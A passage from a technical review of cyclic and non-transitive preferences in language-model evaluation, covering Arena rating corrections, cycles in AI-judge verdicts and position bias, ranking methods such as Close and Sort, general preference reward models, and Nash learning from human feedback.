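The prediction is the score gap divided by this spread. If both variances are 1, the spread is 1.41 for two uncorrelated models and 1 for two models with a covariance of 0.5. The same score gap therefore counts 1.41 times as much for the second pair. Because the spread is always positive, the covariance model, like the lineage multipliers, cannot represent a cycle.

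A separate covariance for every pair would require thousands of numbers. Bakshi and colleagues instead tested a version that gives each language model three numbers that determine its covariances with all the others and a fourth for its own variance. Votes on pairs still cannot determine all the correlations, because the votes on each pair provide information only about the spread of the difference between its two models. A small spread could mean that the two models are highly correlated or that each has a small variance.

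According to Bakshi and colleagues, the held-out results that Ameli and colleagues report are mixed and depend on the measure used.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried combining learned covariances with the lineage correction. The table shows average gains over plain Bradley-Terry across all test votes, in millinats per vote.

| Votes | Rating model | Random votes | Hidden pairs | Later votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
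| 2023–24 | Lineage correction | +0.96 | +1.13 | +0.58 |
| 2023–24 | Lineage correction and covariances | +1.00 | +0.52 | +0.66 |
| 2025 | Similarity correction with six numbers | +1.70 | +0.78 | +1.25 |
| 2025 | Lineage correction and covariances | +0.08 | −1.71 | −1.02 |

On the large vote log, adding hundreds of parameters to the six for lineage barely improved predictions, but on hidden pairs it halved the gain. In the 2025 release, which has far fewer votes, the combined model predicted hidden pairs and later votes worse than plain Bradley-Terry.

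### What the small corrections improve

The small corrections did better than the flexible models in every test, but most of their gain comes from predicting ties. Each correction adjusts both how decisive a pair's votes are and how often the pair ties. On random votes from 2023–24, the tie adjustments alone gained 0.91 millinats, out of 0.96 for the full corrections. A leaderboard that drops ties or counts them as half wins would not benefit from the tie adjustments.

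The multipliers alone improved predictions of the winner by 0.05 millinats per vote on random held-out votes that did not end in a tie, and by 0.29 on the subset of those votes between related models. They brought no detectable gain on later votes. The actual log-odds between related models on random held-out votes were about 9% larger than plain scores predicted, and the multipliers reduced this error to about 4%.

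Log loss gives little credit for such improvements. When a multiplier changes from 1 to k and the score gap is g, the expected gain is about

(k − 1)² × g² / 8

For a gap of 0.5 and a multiplier of 1.1, the gain is 0.3 millinats, and the predicted win rate changes by about one percentage point. That change may matter to a lab deciding whether its new version beats the old one, but it hardly affects the average loss over all votes.

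The lineage correction also hardly affects the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points on the large log, and no two siblings changed places, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. For a lab comparing two versions of a model, direct votes between them are more useful than a correction. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Plain scores based on votes against other opponents retained an error of about 2.5 points, however many votes there were.

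It is unclear whether the correction works on new models. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with fixed multipliers estimated from the 2023–24 votes. They estimated the 2025 models' scores only from votes between unrelated models, then predicted the votes between related ones. Predictions of the winner improved by 0.14 millinats per vote, but the 95% interval ran from −2.92 to +1.68. The tie adjustments carried over better, improving predictions by 9.4 millinats per vote between related models, with an interval above zero.

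The old multipliers were also probably too large for the new models. The single multiplier that best fitted the 2025 votes between related models was 1.11, while the old ones were 1.41 for versions, 1.25 for sizes and 1.12 for other pairs from one lab. The test included only nine labs, so the difference could be chance or a real change between the two periods.

### Cycles that pooling could hide

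All these rating models predict votes pooled across people and prompts. Pooling can create a cycle from groups that each have a clear order, as in Condorcet's example, but it can also hide cycles within groups. Suppose that on coding prompts A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and that on writing prompts all three results are reversed. With equal numbers of votes on each kind of prompt, every matchup is even overall, so no test of the totals would find a cycle.

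Perfect cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation could hide large cyclic components. Suppose 20 equally common types of prompt each have an unrelated cyclic component. Pooling them would shrink the typical remainder by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The typical remainder of 0.09 implied by Xing's results could then come from remainders of 0.4 within each type, which would change win rates by about ten percentage points in close matchups.

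This does not make hidden cycles likely, because cycles can cancel between groups only if something produces them within the groups. These cycles could come from finer divisions among the prompts or voters, or from people who change their criteria from one comparison to the next. The effect of finer divisions should weaken as the groups become narrower.

Xing repeated the bootstrap test on separate types of prompt. For coding prompts, the cyclic component made up 8.1% of the squared total, compared with an average of 4.5% from noise alone (p = 0.088). For creative prompts it made up 4.1%, compared with 2.9% from noise, and mathematical prompts showed no excess. Each type had too few votes for a firm conclusion, and even a significant excess could come from sibling models or other departures that contain no cycle. The result for all prompts together is also somewhat fragile, since counting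 ties as half wins raises its p-value from 0.008 to 0.06.

Bakshi and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and gave each language model a separate score for each topic. With these separate scores, the multipliers rose from 1.24 to 1.46 for versions and from 1.15 to 1.20 for sizes. They should have fallen toward 1 if differences between the topics explained the decisive votes between related models. Differences between prompts within a topic could still contribute, and the analysis did not allow for cycles within a topic.

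No public set of votes is well suited to finding such cycles. The large log records features such as language and whether a prompt involves code, but not the prompts themselves. The 2025 release includes the prompts, but it averages only 98 votes per possible pair of models, or about five in each of 20 topics. Detecting even a remainder of 0.4 would take about 32 votes on each of three matchups, if the analyst knew in advance which three models to test. An analyst could combine evidence across many triples, or fit arrows separately to the code and non-code votes in the large log and test them on held-out votes. Neither Xing nor Bakshi and colleagues report such a test.

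Other research on differences between groups also gives each group one score per model. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) presents a method that trains a language model to produce a separate set of Bradley-Terry scores for every prompt. Cycles can then appear only when the votes on different prompts are combined. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the top of a ranking leaves out a large group of users. Under its standard, no more than roughly 1/k of users may prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in the top k. Bradley-Terry rankings of Arena models can fail this standard. That is evidence that users disagree, but a group can be left out even if there are no cycles.

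In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the overall ranking from the 2025 votes mixes groups with consistent but conflicting preferences, divided mainly by language. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to each of 388 groups of votes, some with as few as 50, and found much larger gaps between scores within language groups than in the overall ranking.

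Overfitting could produce much of this pattern, because Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. Linking 52 models takes votes on at least 51 pairs, so a group of 50 votes cannot compare them all, even indirectly. In such small groups, a model can easily win all its votes, which leaves it with no finite best-fitting score. Moondra and colleagues also report smaller gaps for random groups, but that rules out overfitting only if the random groups were as small as the language groups. Their rankings for types of task, which generally use more votes, resembled the overall ranking.

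Two of their other figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same pair went the other way. The same share would cancel out if the better model in each pair won 64% of the time, even if every voter had the same preferences. They also find that five rankings cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well enough. By that standard, one ranking with wide gaps between models' scores and its exact reverse would together cover nearly every vote, even if people voted at random.

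Language could still matter, since chatbots differ in how well they write each language. A fair test would fit the language rankings to some votes, use them to predict other votes, and check whether arrows predict those votes better.

The analyses by Moondra and colleagues and by Bakshi and colleagues appeared in 2026 but use no votes from after July 2025. Arena has since begun counting converted one-model chats, which contain more coding. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts.

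## Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

A language model acting as a judge can compare every pair among three answers to a prompt, in both orders and as often as a researcher likes. Its verdicts can therefore show whether its choices form a cycle, which Arena's votes cannot show for a single annotator. Developers use such judges mainly because human annotators are slow and expensive. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 prompts, the judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The test records the probability the judge gave each choice, and a model's win rate is the average probability given to its answers over all the prompts.

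### Ranking every model against one baseline

AlpacaEval compares each model with a single opponent, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by their win rates against it. Adding a model therefore takes one set of comparisons, however long the leaderboard is. But the ranking depends on the choice of baseline unless the results are strongly transitive. The table shows that in the earlier example, where the results are only weakly transitive, the ranking changes with the baseline even though the models have a clear order.

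| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 38% | 45% | A, C, B |
| B | 62% | 50% | 27% | A, B, C |
| C | 55% | 73% | 50% | B, A, C |

The three baselines give three different orders, although the results contain no cycle.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a ranking depends on the choice of baseline model. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge all 190 pairs among 20 models, then ranked the models using each one in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on the ranks of 61% of the models. These figures count a move of one place as a change, and chance can easily swap two closely matched models.

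The win rates contained no cycles between whole models. In the example that Xu and colleagues highlight, GPT-4-Turbo ties with GPT-4o, which beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the results were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it wins 72% of the time. The rankings depend on the baseline because of such uneven margins, which may come from chance or from real differences.

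### Cycles on single prompts

Cycles do appear on individual prompts. For each prompt, the judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the four probabilities. They treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. Their main count includes inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The table also gives their count without the tie band, and that count includes only true cycles.

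| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

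True cycles are rare for both judges compared with the 25% of prompts on which random verdicts would form a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo, they are most common in the last row, where the three models are closest in strength. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is less transitive holds only if inconsistent ties count as well as true cycles. A judge with few cycles isn't necessarily a good one, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce any.

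Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, can produce a cycle even when the judge has no preference between the answers themselves. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. If A comes before B, B before C, and C before A in the three comparisons, its verdicts form a cycle. Repeating each comparison in the opposite order reverses all three verdicts, so each pair averages out to a tie.

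For the models in the last row, GPT-4-Turbo favored the same answer in both orders, for all three pairs, on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of the 68 prompts with inconsistent results was among those 217, so the rate of inconsistency was 0.5% for prompts with stable verdicts and 11.4% for the rest. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias cannot be the only cause, since some inconsistency remains when the verdicts are stable, but here only a single prompt supports that argument.

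However, position bias may not have caused the other 67. When two answers are almost equally good, a judge is more likely to be swayed by their order, but also more likely to make random errors. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning first raised the number of prompts with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but the number with inconsistent results also rose, from 68 to 153.

Careless judging can also create a cycle between whole models. When Xu and colleagues used one verdict per pair of models on each prompt, with the answers in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The cycle disappeared when they averaged repeated verdicts with the answers in both orders.

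### A round-robin of 20 models

To avoid depending on one baseline, Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all 190 pairs. They compared the resulting ranking and AlpacaEval's own with Arena's style-corrected ranking from September 2024. The table gives two rank correlations. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

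| Ranking | Spearman correlation with Arena | Kendall correlation with Arena | Pairs ordered differently from Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The round-robin agreed better with Arena, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more. The gain from the round-robin may also have little to do with transitivity. Each model faces 19 opponents instead of one, which reduces noise even if the judge is consistent.

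A full round-robin requires many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also tried matching each new model with opponents whose scores were close to its current estimate. Adding a twentieth model this way takes about five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

### Finding the best order when results cycle

A leaderboard has to list models in some order even when the results cycle, and Bradley-Terry scores do not always give the order that contradicts the fewest results. In the cycle used to explain the Hodge decomposition, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. The scores rank the models A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three results. The order A, B, C contradicts only C's 55% win rate over A.

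The best order can be defined as the one most likely to match every result if each pair met once. The order A, B, C has probability 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.45 ≈ 19%, compared with 13% for A, C, B. Equivalently, the best order maximizes the sum of the log-odds of each model beating every model below it. With many models, finding this order is computationally hard in general.

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found a fast exact solution for any matchup matrix of rank two, the kind that a single disc can represent. The method has four steps:

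1. Represent each model as an arrow in the disc.
2. Add a closing arrow equal to minus the sum of the others, so that all the arrows laid end to end form a closed polygon.
3. Sort the arrows counterclockwise by direction.
4. Read off the models in that order, starting just after the closing arrow.

This works because an order's total equals twice the signed area of the polygon, and sorting the arrows by direction makes the polygon convex, which maximizes its area. In the three-model example, one disc fits the results exactly, with arrows for A, B and C at 90, 180 and 293 degrees. The closing arrow is at 321 degrees, so the order is A, B, C. For additive results, the method sorts the models by score.

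Real results rarely fit one disc exactly, so the method first finds the closest matrix of rank two. Liu, Chen and Yan tested it on ten AI judges' scores for answers to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. They divided 63 models into nine groups of seven with similar strength, and 200 prompts into 40 blocks of five. Each combination of judge, group and block gave one profile, a table of results among seven models on five prompts. Of the 3,600 profiles, 1,249 contained a cycle of three models.

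The judges scored each answer separately, and the higher score counted as a win, so a judge's verdicts on a single prompt could not form a cycle. The cycles appeared only when the researchers combined the verdicts from five prompts, as in Condorcet's paradox. Chance could easily produce them. If three models were equally good and their scores random, majorities over five prompts would form a cycle about 7% of the time. Seven such models make 35 sets of three, so they would average 2.4 cycles per profile.

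The rank-two matrices captured 89% of the squared log-odds overall and 84% in the 1,249 cyclic profiles, but only 103 of those profiles were still cyclic after the approximation. In the others, the disc mostly described an order. The disc also had 11 free parameters to fit just 21 matchups.

The next table compares the orders from Close and Sort with those from five standard rules. It gives the difference between the orders' totals as a percentage of the sum of all the margins, and a positive number means Close and Sort did better.

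| Rule | What it ranks models by | Cyclic profiles | Profiles without cycles | All profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Fitted scores | +3.3 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| Borda | Average log-odds | +4.3 | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| Copeland | Opponents beaten minus opponents lost to | +1.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Rank Centrality | A random walk that favors winners | +3.7 | +1.6 | +2.3 |
| Schulze | Strongest chains of wins | +4.1 | −1.7 | +0.3 |

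Close and Sort beats every other rule when there are cycles, but loses to Copeland and Schulze when there are none. Without cycles or ties, counting the opponents each model beats already gives the best possible order, and the rank-two approximation can fail to find it.

The approximation is unnecessary for seven models because a computer can check all 5,040 orders. It would be more useful on a long leaderboard, but the method needs a result for every pair of models, which Arena's log does not have.

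### Summarizing verdicts and predicting new ones

The table shows how well each order summarizes the results used to build it, not how well it would match the same judge's verdicts on new prompts. Liu, Chen and Yan tested recovery of the true pattern only in simulations, where the true matrix had rank two. With 64 comparisons per pair, their order matched the true pattern better than the best order for the observed results did in 86% of simulated profiles, because the approximation removed noise. A researcher could run a real test with the judge data by building the order from one block of prompts and scoring it on another.

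Xu and colleagues' counts of cycles also describe verdicts already given. Their comparison with Arena checks the order of the models against separate human votes, but not how often one model beats another. Neither study tests whether a rating with several numbers per model predicts an AI judge's unseen verdicts better than a single score does.

### Preferences or faults of the judge

A judge makes an error if its verdict changes when the answers swap places, because the order doesn't affect which answer is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of about equal length, drawn from 200 news articles, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. The judges usually favored the summary next to the article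 in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

Zarei and colleagues then looked for cycles among sets of three summaries for which all three verdicts were the same in both orders. At most 1.7% of these sets formed a cycle, and in half of the tests none did. However, this filter left only 117 to 365 of 800 sets per test and probably removed many of the close comparisons in which a real cycle would be most likely.

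Unstable verdicts also contain little information about quality. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with reference answers on 60% to 69% of pairs with stable verdicts, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs whose verdicts changed with the order.

Newer judges may produce fewer cycles. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested as judges. Across 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. Models with a strong position bias were more likely to have cycles, and leaving them out weakened the correlation to −0.60.

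Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). Even with the wording and order fixed, the choices violated strong transitivity more than any single ranking with random error could explain.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings to each model's choices, treating each choice as coming from one of the rankings. On held-out pairs, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking, and the gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. This evidence of predictive accuracy comes from choices between items, not from verdicts on chatbots' answers.

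A lasting pattern may reflect errors rather than preferences, however, because the inconsistencies also appeared on factual questions, which have one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted a mixture of rankings in which Denver was the third-largest of 50 cities in two rankings and 41st in the main one. An AI judge could make similarly stable but contradictory errors about the quality of answers.

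### Removing the verdicts that form cycles

Some researchers treat cycles as errors and delete them. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this when an AI judge's verdicts serve as rewards for training another model. The paper reports cycles in 5.0% of sets of four answers judged by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. Its method puts the answers in an approximate best order, discards every verdict that contradicts that order, and rewards each answer according to its remaining wins minus losses. *ELSPR* (2025) uses a related approach to clean the data that train the judges themselves.

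A model trained on the repaired verdicts scored 52.9% on a newer version of Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6% for plain win rates and 52.5% for scores from the Hodge decomposition. Results varied by about one point between training runs, so the advantage over the Hodge scores could be due to chance.

A low rate of cycles is also a poor target when choosing a judge's instructions. In *Voting with the Graph*, instructions that encouraged ties reduced cycles from 6.7% to 2.3% but lowered the judge's accuracy from 86% to 77%. The paper acknowledges that if some cycles reflect real trade-offs between qualities such as accuracy and creativity, its method for removing cycles could delete valid preferences.

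## Models of preference between single answers

A leaderboard ranks whole language models, each with hundreds or thousands of votes, so a rating system can store numbers for each model and estimate them from its results. Developers who train language models, however, need to predict which of two answers to one prompt an annotator would prefer. Nearly every answer is new and has no past results, so its rating can only come from its text.

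### Reward models

The usual tool is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. It applies the Bradley-Terry model to answers:

log-odds that annotators prefer A to B = A's reward − B's reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use log loss to fit the network to pairs of answers labeled with the preferred one. They then train a language model to give answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

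A reward model gives each answer one reward, so its predictions for any prompt are additive and it cannot represent a cycle among three answers. A network that takes two answers together as input can represent a cycle, but comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 runs of the network instead of 16, and swapping the two answers can change its prediction.

### An arrow for every answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that can represent cycles and still needs only one run per answer. It compares answers A and B in three steps:

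1. The network turns the prompt and each answer into a vector, whose coordinates come in pairs. Each pair is an arrow in a plane.
2. The model rotates A's arrow a quarter turn in every plane, so (u, v) becomes (−v, u).
3. It multiplies the rotated coordinates by B's matching coordinates and adds up the products.

With one plane, the result is (A's u × B's v) − (A's v × B's u), which is the arrow term in vector Elo. With several planes, it is a sum of discs. Vector Elo learns a player's arrow from that player's games, while this network learns to calculate arrows from text, so it can compare answers that weren't in its training data. The network also weights each plane according to the prompt.

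Zhang and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry as the special case in which every v is the same constant, but their main version scales every vector to length 1, so with one plane all the answers lie on a circle. Additive results require the answers to lie on a straight line, which a circle can approximate only over a short arc. A second plane solves this because it can hold the rest of each vector's length without affecting any comparison. More planes therefore help the model represent ordinary differences in quality as well as cycles, so better predictions with more planes are not by themselves evidence of cycles.

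### Artificial cycles and reward benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cyclic preferences they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI rated several answers to each prompt for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, as some of Tversky's participants did with gambles. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on truthfulness. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, the general preference model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got 50% to 63% right.

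The researchers compare the reward model's performance to random guessing, but a model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of the three results in a cycle right, so the most it could have scored was 67%. The test shows that the general preference model can learn cycles that researchers put into the data, but it doesn't show that annotators' preferences contain any.

They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two answers. On Gemma 2B, a small language model, the average score was 74.9% with Bradley-Terry and 82.3% with three planes. Huang, Li and colleagues later retrained these models in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) and got a much better Bradley-Terry baseline.

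| Network and study | Bradley-Terry | One plane | Two planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

On Gemma 2B, the gain from one plane shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.2, so most of the original gain came from a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues used the same scaling factor in the loss for every model, which may partly explain the weak baseline.

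Even the remaining gain cannot come from representing cycles in the test. A single pair of answers contains no cycle, so a reward model could in principle get every RewardBench pair right. The arrows may make learning easier, or the extra numbers and the fixed vector length may help the network generalize. Such details change the score by about as much as the remaining gain. When Zhang and colleagues removed the length constraint from the one-plane model, its score rose by 1.5 points on Gemma 2B and fell by 0.6 on Llama 3.1 8B.

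### Adding an explicit score

Huang and colleagues propose a hybrid reward-cyclic model, which adds an ordinary reward to the arrows:

log-odds that annotators prefer A to B = A's reward − B's reward + arrow term

This model is vector Elo with every number calculated from text. It is meant to handle prompts where one answer beats all the others and the others beat one another in a cycle. A single disc cannot represent that combination, as explained earlier, but two planes can, with the cycle in one and the dominant answer's advantage in the other.

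Huang and colleagues argue that any fixed number of planes will fail for some cycle, whereas a large enough reward can always put the dominant answer first. But their proof fixes the cycle's arrows in advance and repeats the same circle in every plane. A model whose arrows were not fixed would fit that cycle in one plane and leave the others free. The limitation applies only to cycles complex enough to need every plane.

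The hybrid learned faster than the two-plane model and ended with higher accuracy on artificial data with one dominant answer and three in a cycle. The one-plane model failed to learn the cycle. The researchers then used RewardBench 2, where a model usually must pick the one correct answer from four.

| Network | Bradley-Terry | One plane | Two planes | Reward and one plane | Reward and two planes |
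|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 57.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.0% | 70.7% |

The hybrid leads by about one point on each network. Removing one of its components, such as the cap on rewards or the prompt-dependent weights, changed its average by −1.1 to +0.6 points, so a lead of this size could easily come from small design choices. On the part of the benchmark with several equally valid answers, which Huang and colleagues emphasize, the hybrid scored 74.51% on Llama 3.1 8B and the best alternatives scored 73.53%. Scores in that part rise in steps of 1/102, so this lead amounts to one prompt. As on RewardBench, a model that gives each answer a single reward could in principle pass every test.

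The split between reward and cycle is also imperfect. The arrows should average zero, as in vector Elo, but in one trained hybrid they averaged (0.13, −0.51). The arrows therefore encoded some of the differences in quality, so the reward alone would not rank answers by average strength.

### Language models trained with these preferences

A preference model that scores well on a benchmark may still work poorly for training a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in three rounds. In each round, the model gave several answers to every prompt, and training raised the probability of the answers that did best on average against the others. The table shows the final results on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

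| Preference model used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, Gemma 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General preference, Gemma 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General preference, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The general preference model raised the uncorrected win rate but made answers longer, and its win rate was lower than Bradley-Terry's after correction for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's vectors may capture the value of thorough answers. A simpler explanation is that the judge rates longer answers higher. When the researchers adjusted the training for length, the two models' corrected win rates after one round were almost identical, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

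In Huang and colleagues' version of this experiment, the hybrid raised the corrected win rate from 40.1% with Bradley-Terry to 43.0% when Gemma 2B was the preference model, but made no difference with Llama 3.1 8B. Their best results, 44.8% and 41.9%, came from giving the reward more weight than the arrow term, especially in early rounds. In round t, the reward had weight 1 + 1/√t and the arrow term 1 − 1/√t, so the arrows had no influence in the first round and 42% of their normal weight in the third. With Llama 3.1 8B, the reverse schedule, which starts with the arrows alone, gave 38.7%, compared with 40.6% for constant weights.

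*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. The trained model had a corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for a model trained similarly with a Bradley-Terry reward, and its answers were shorter. For each plane, the method averages an answer's results against a group of other answers. It then puts these averages on a common scale and combines them into one number. It also reduces the weight of any plane that begins to dominate training.

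This gain is unlikely to come from cycles. If three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin, each answer's average margin is zero, so the cycle has no effect on training. The method is designed to stop a language model from raising its score through one quality, such as length, at the expense of the rest. Representing each answer with several numbers can help prevent this even if preferences never cycle.

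### What to aim for when no answer beats all the others

If preferences between answers do cycle, training needs a target other than a single answer that beats all the others. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time on average. In their game, two language models each answer the same prompt, and the preferred answer wins. The mixture is a Nash equilibrium of this game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

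Three answers to one prompt can form the earlier cycle, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 55%. Bradley-Terry gives A the highest score, so a language model trained only to maximize reward would always answer A. Another model that always answered C would beat it 55% of the time.

In the equilibrium, each answer's share is proportional to how far the matchup between the other two is from even. These distances are 10 points for B against C, 5 for C against A, and 20 for A against B, so the shares of A, B and C are 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

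| Rival's answer | Against A (2/7) | Against B (1/7) | Against C (4/7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

C has the largest share because A would otherwise profit from its big advantage over B, and only C beats A.

Cycles among lower-ranked answers do not affect the target. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which a fourth answer beats all three answers in a cycle, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth answer every time.

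Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also less sensitive to the makeup of the population. In their example, three equally large groups produce a cycle of preferences among three answers, with each answer preferred to the next by the same margin. A slight change in the groups' sizes makes reward training switch entirely from one answer to another, while the equilibrium still gives each answer a probability of about a third.

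But the equilibrium can also change abruptly. If C beat A only 49% of the time in the worked example, A would beat both of the others, and its share would rise from 2/7 to 1. A small error in one close matchup can therefore change the target completely, although the penalty for leaving the original behavior makes the change less abrupt. Training can make such errors worse because, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out, it favors the answers that a preference model overrates.

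The equilibrium is also difficult to reach, because a language model that keeps adapting to beat its current self can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it, as the simulated populations of Go programs did. Munos and colleagues instead train the model against a blend of its current and original versions. They prove that, in an idealized version of the method, the final model converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes the penalty, so there is no need to store and average earlier models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in plain self-play and adds an outer procedure to stabilize the training.

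### Whether a cycle belongs to anyone

The main objection to these models is that a cycle in pooled preferences may not exist in any one annotator's preferences. If the cycle arises because annotators disagree, as in the three-voter example, a separate reward model for each annotator would be more appropriate.

Low-rank reward modeling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, makes this practical. All annotators share a few reward functions, and each annotator has personal weights for them. Suppose two shared functions give A the values (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87).

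| Annotator's weights | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | A, B, C |
| (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | B, C, A |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | C, A, B |

These are the same orders as in the three-voter example, so the majorities form a cycle. A general preference model can represent this cycle with the same three points as its arrows. A researcher therefore cannot tell from pooled votes which description is right, and needs to know who cast each vote.

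Each of these annotators would get their favorite answer every time from separate models, but a third of the time from the equilibrium mixture.

Standard training data often hide this disagreement. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) notes that researchers usually combine annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar rule before fitting a reward model, and a majority vote records a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous choice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that reward models predict similar score gaps between answers whether annotators agreed or were divided, even when the training used every annotator's label. Formenti and colleagues argue that although a preference probability can describe how often a randomly chosen annotator would prefer A, it should represent a single decision maker's judgment when it serves as a goal.

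*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) warns that one person may provide too few comparisons to train an accurate separate model, and considers grouping similar people. Sometimes a developer also needs one policy for everyone, or knows nothing about a new user, and must then combine conflicting preferences. The equilibrium is one defensible way to do that. Separate reward models also would not remove cycles within one person's choices, the other source of cycles listed in *REBEL* (2024).

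A third possibility is that the cycles are measurement errors. If annotators overlook flaws that are hard to notice, as Xing proposes, a model that reproduces their cycles also reproduces their oversights. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate answer quality from annotators' attention and habits. A 50% result may mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. More careful judging would help in that case, but arrows and personal models would not.

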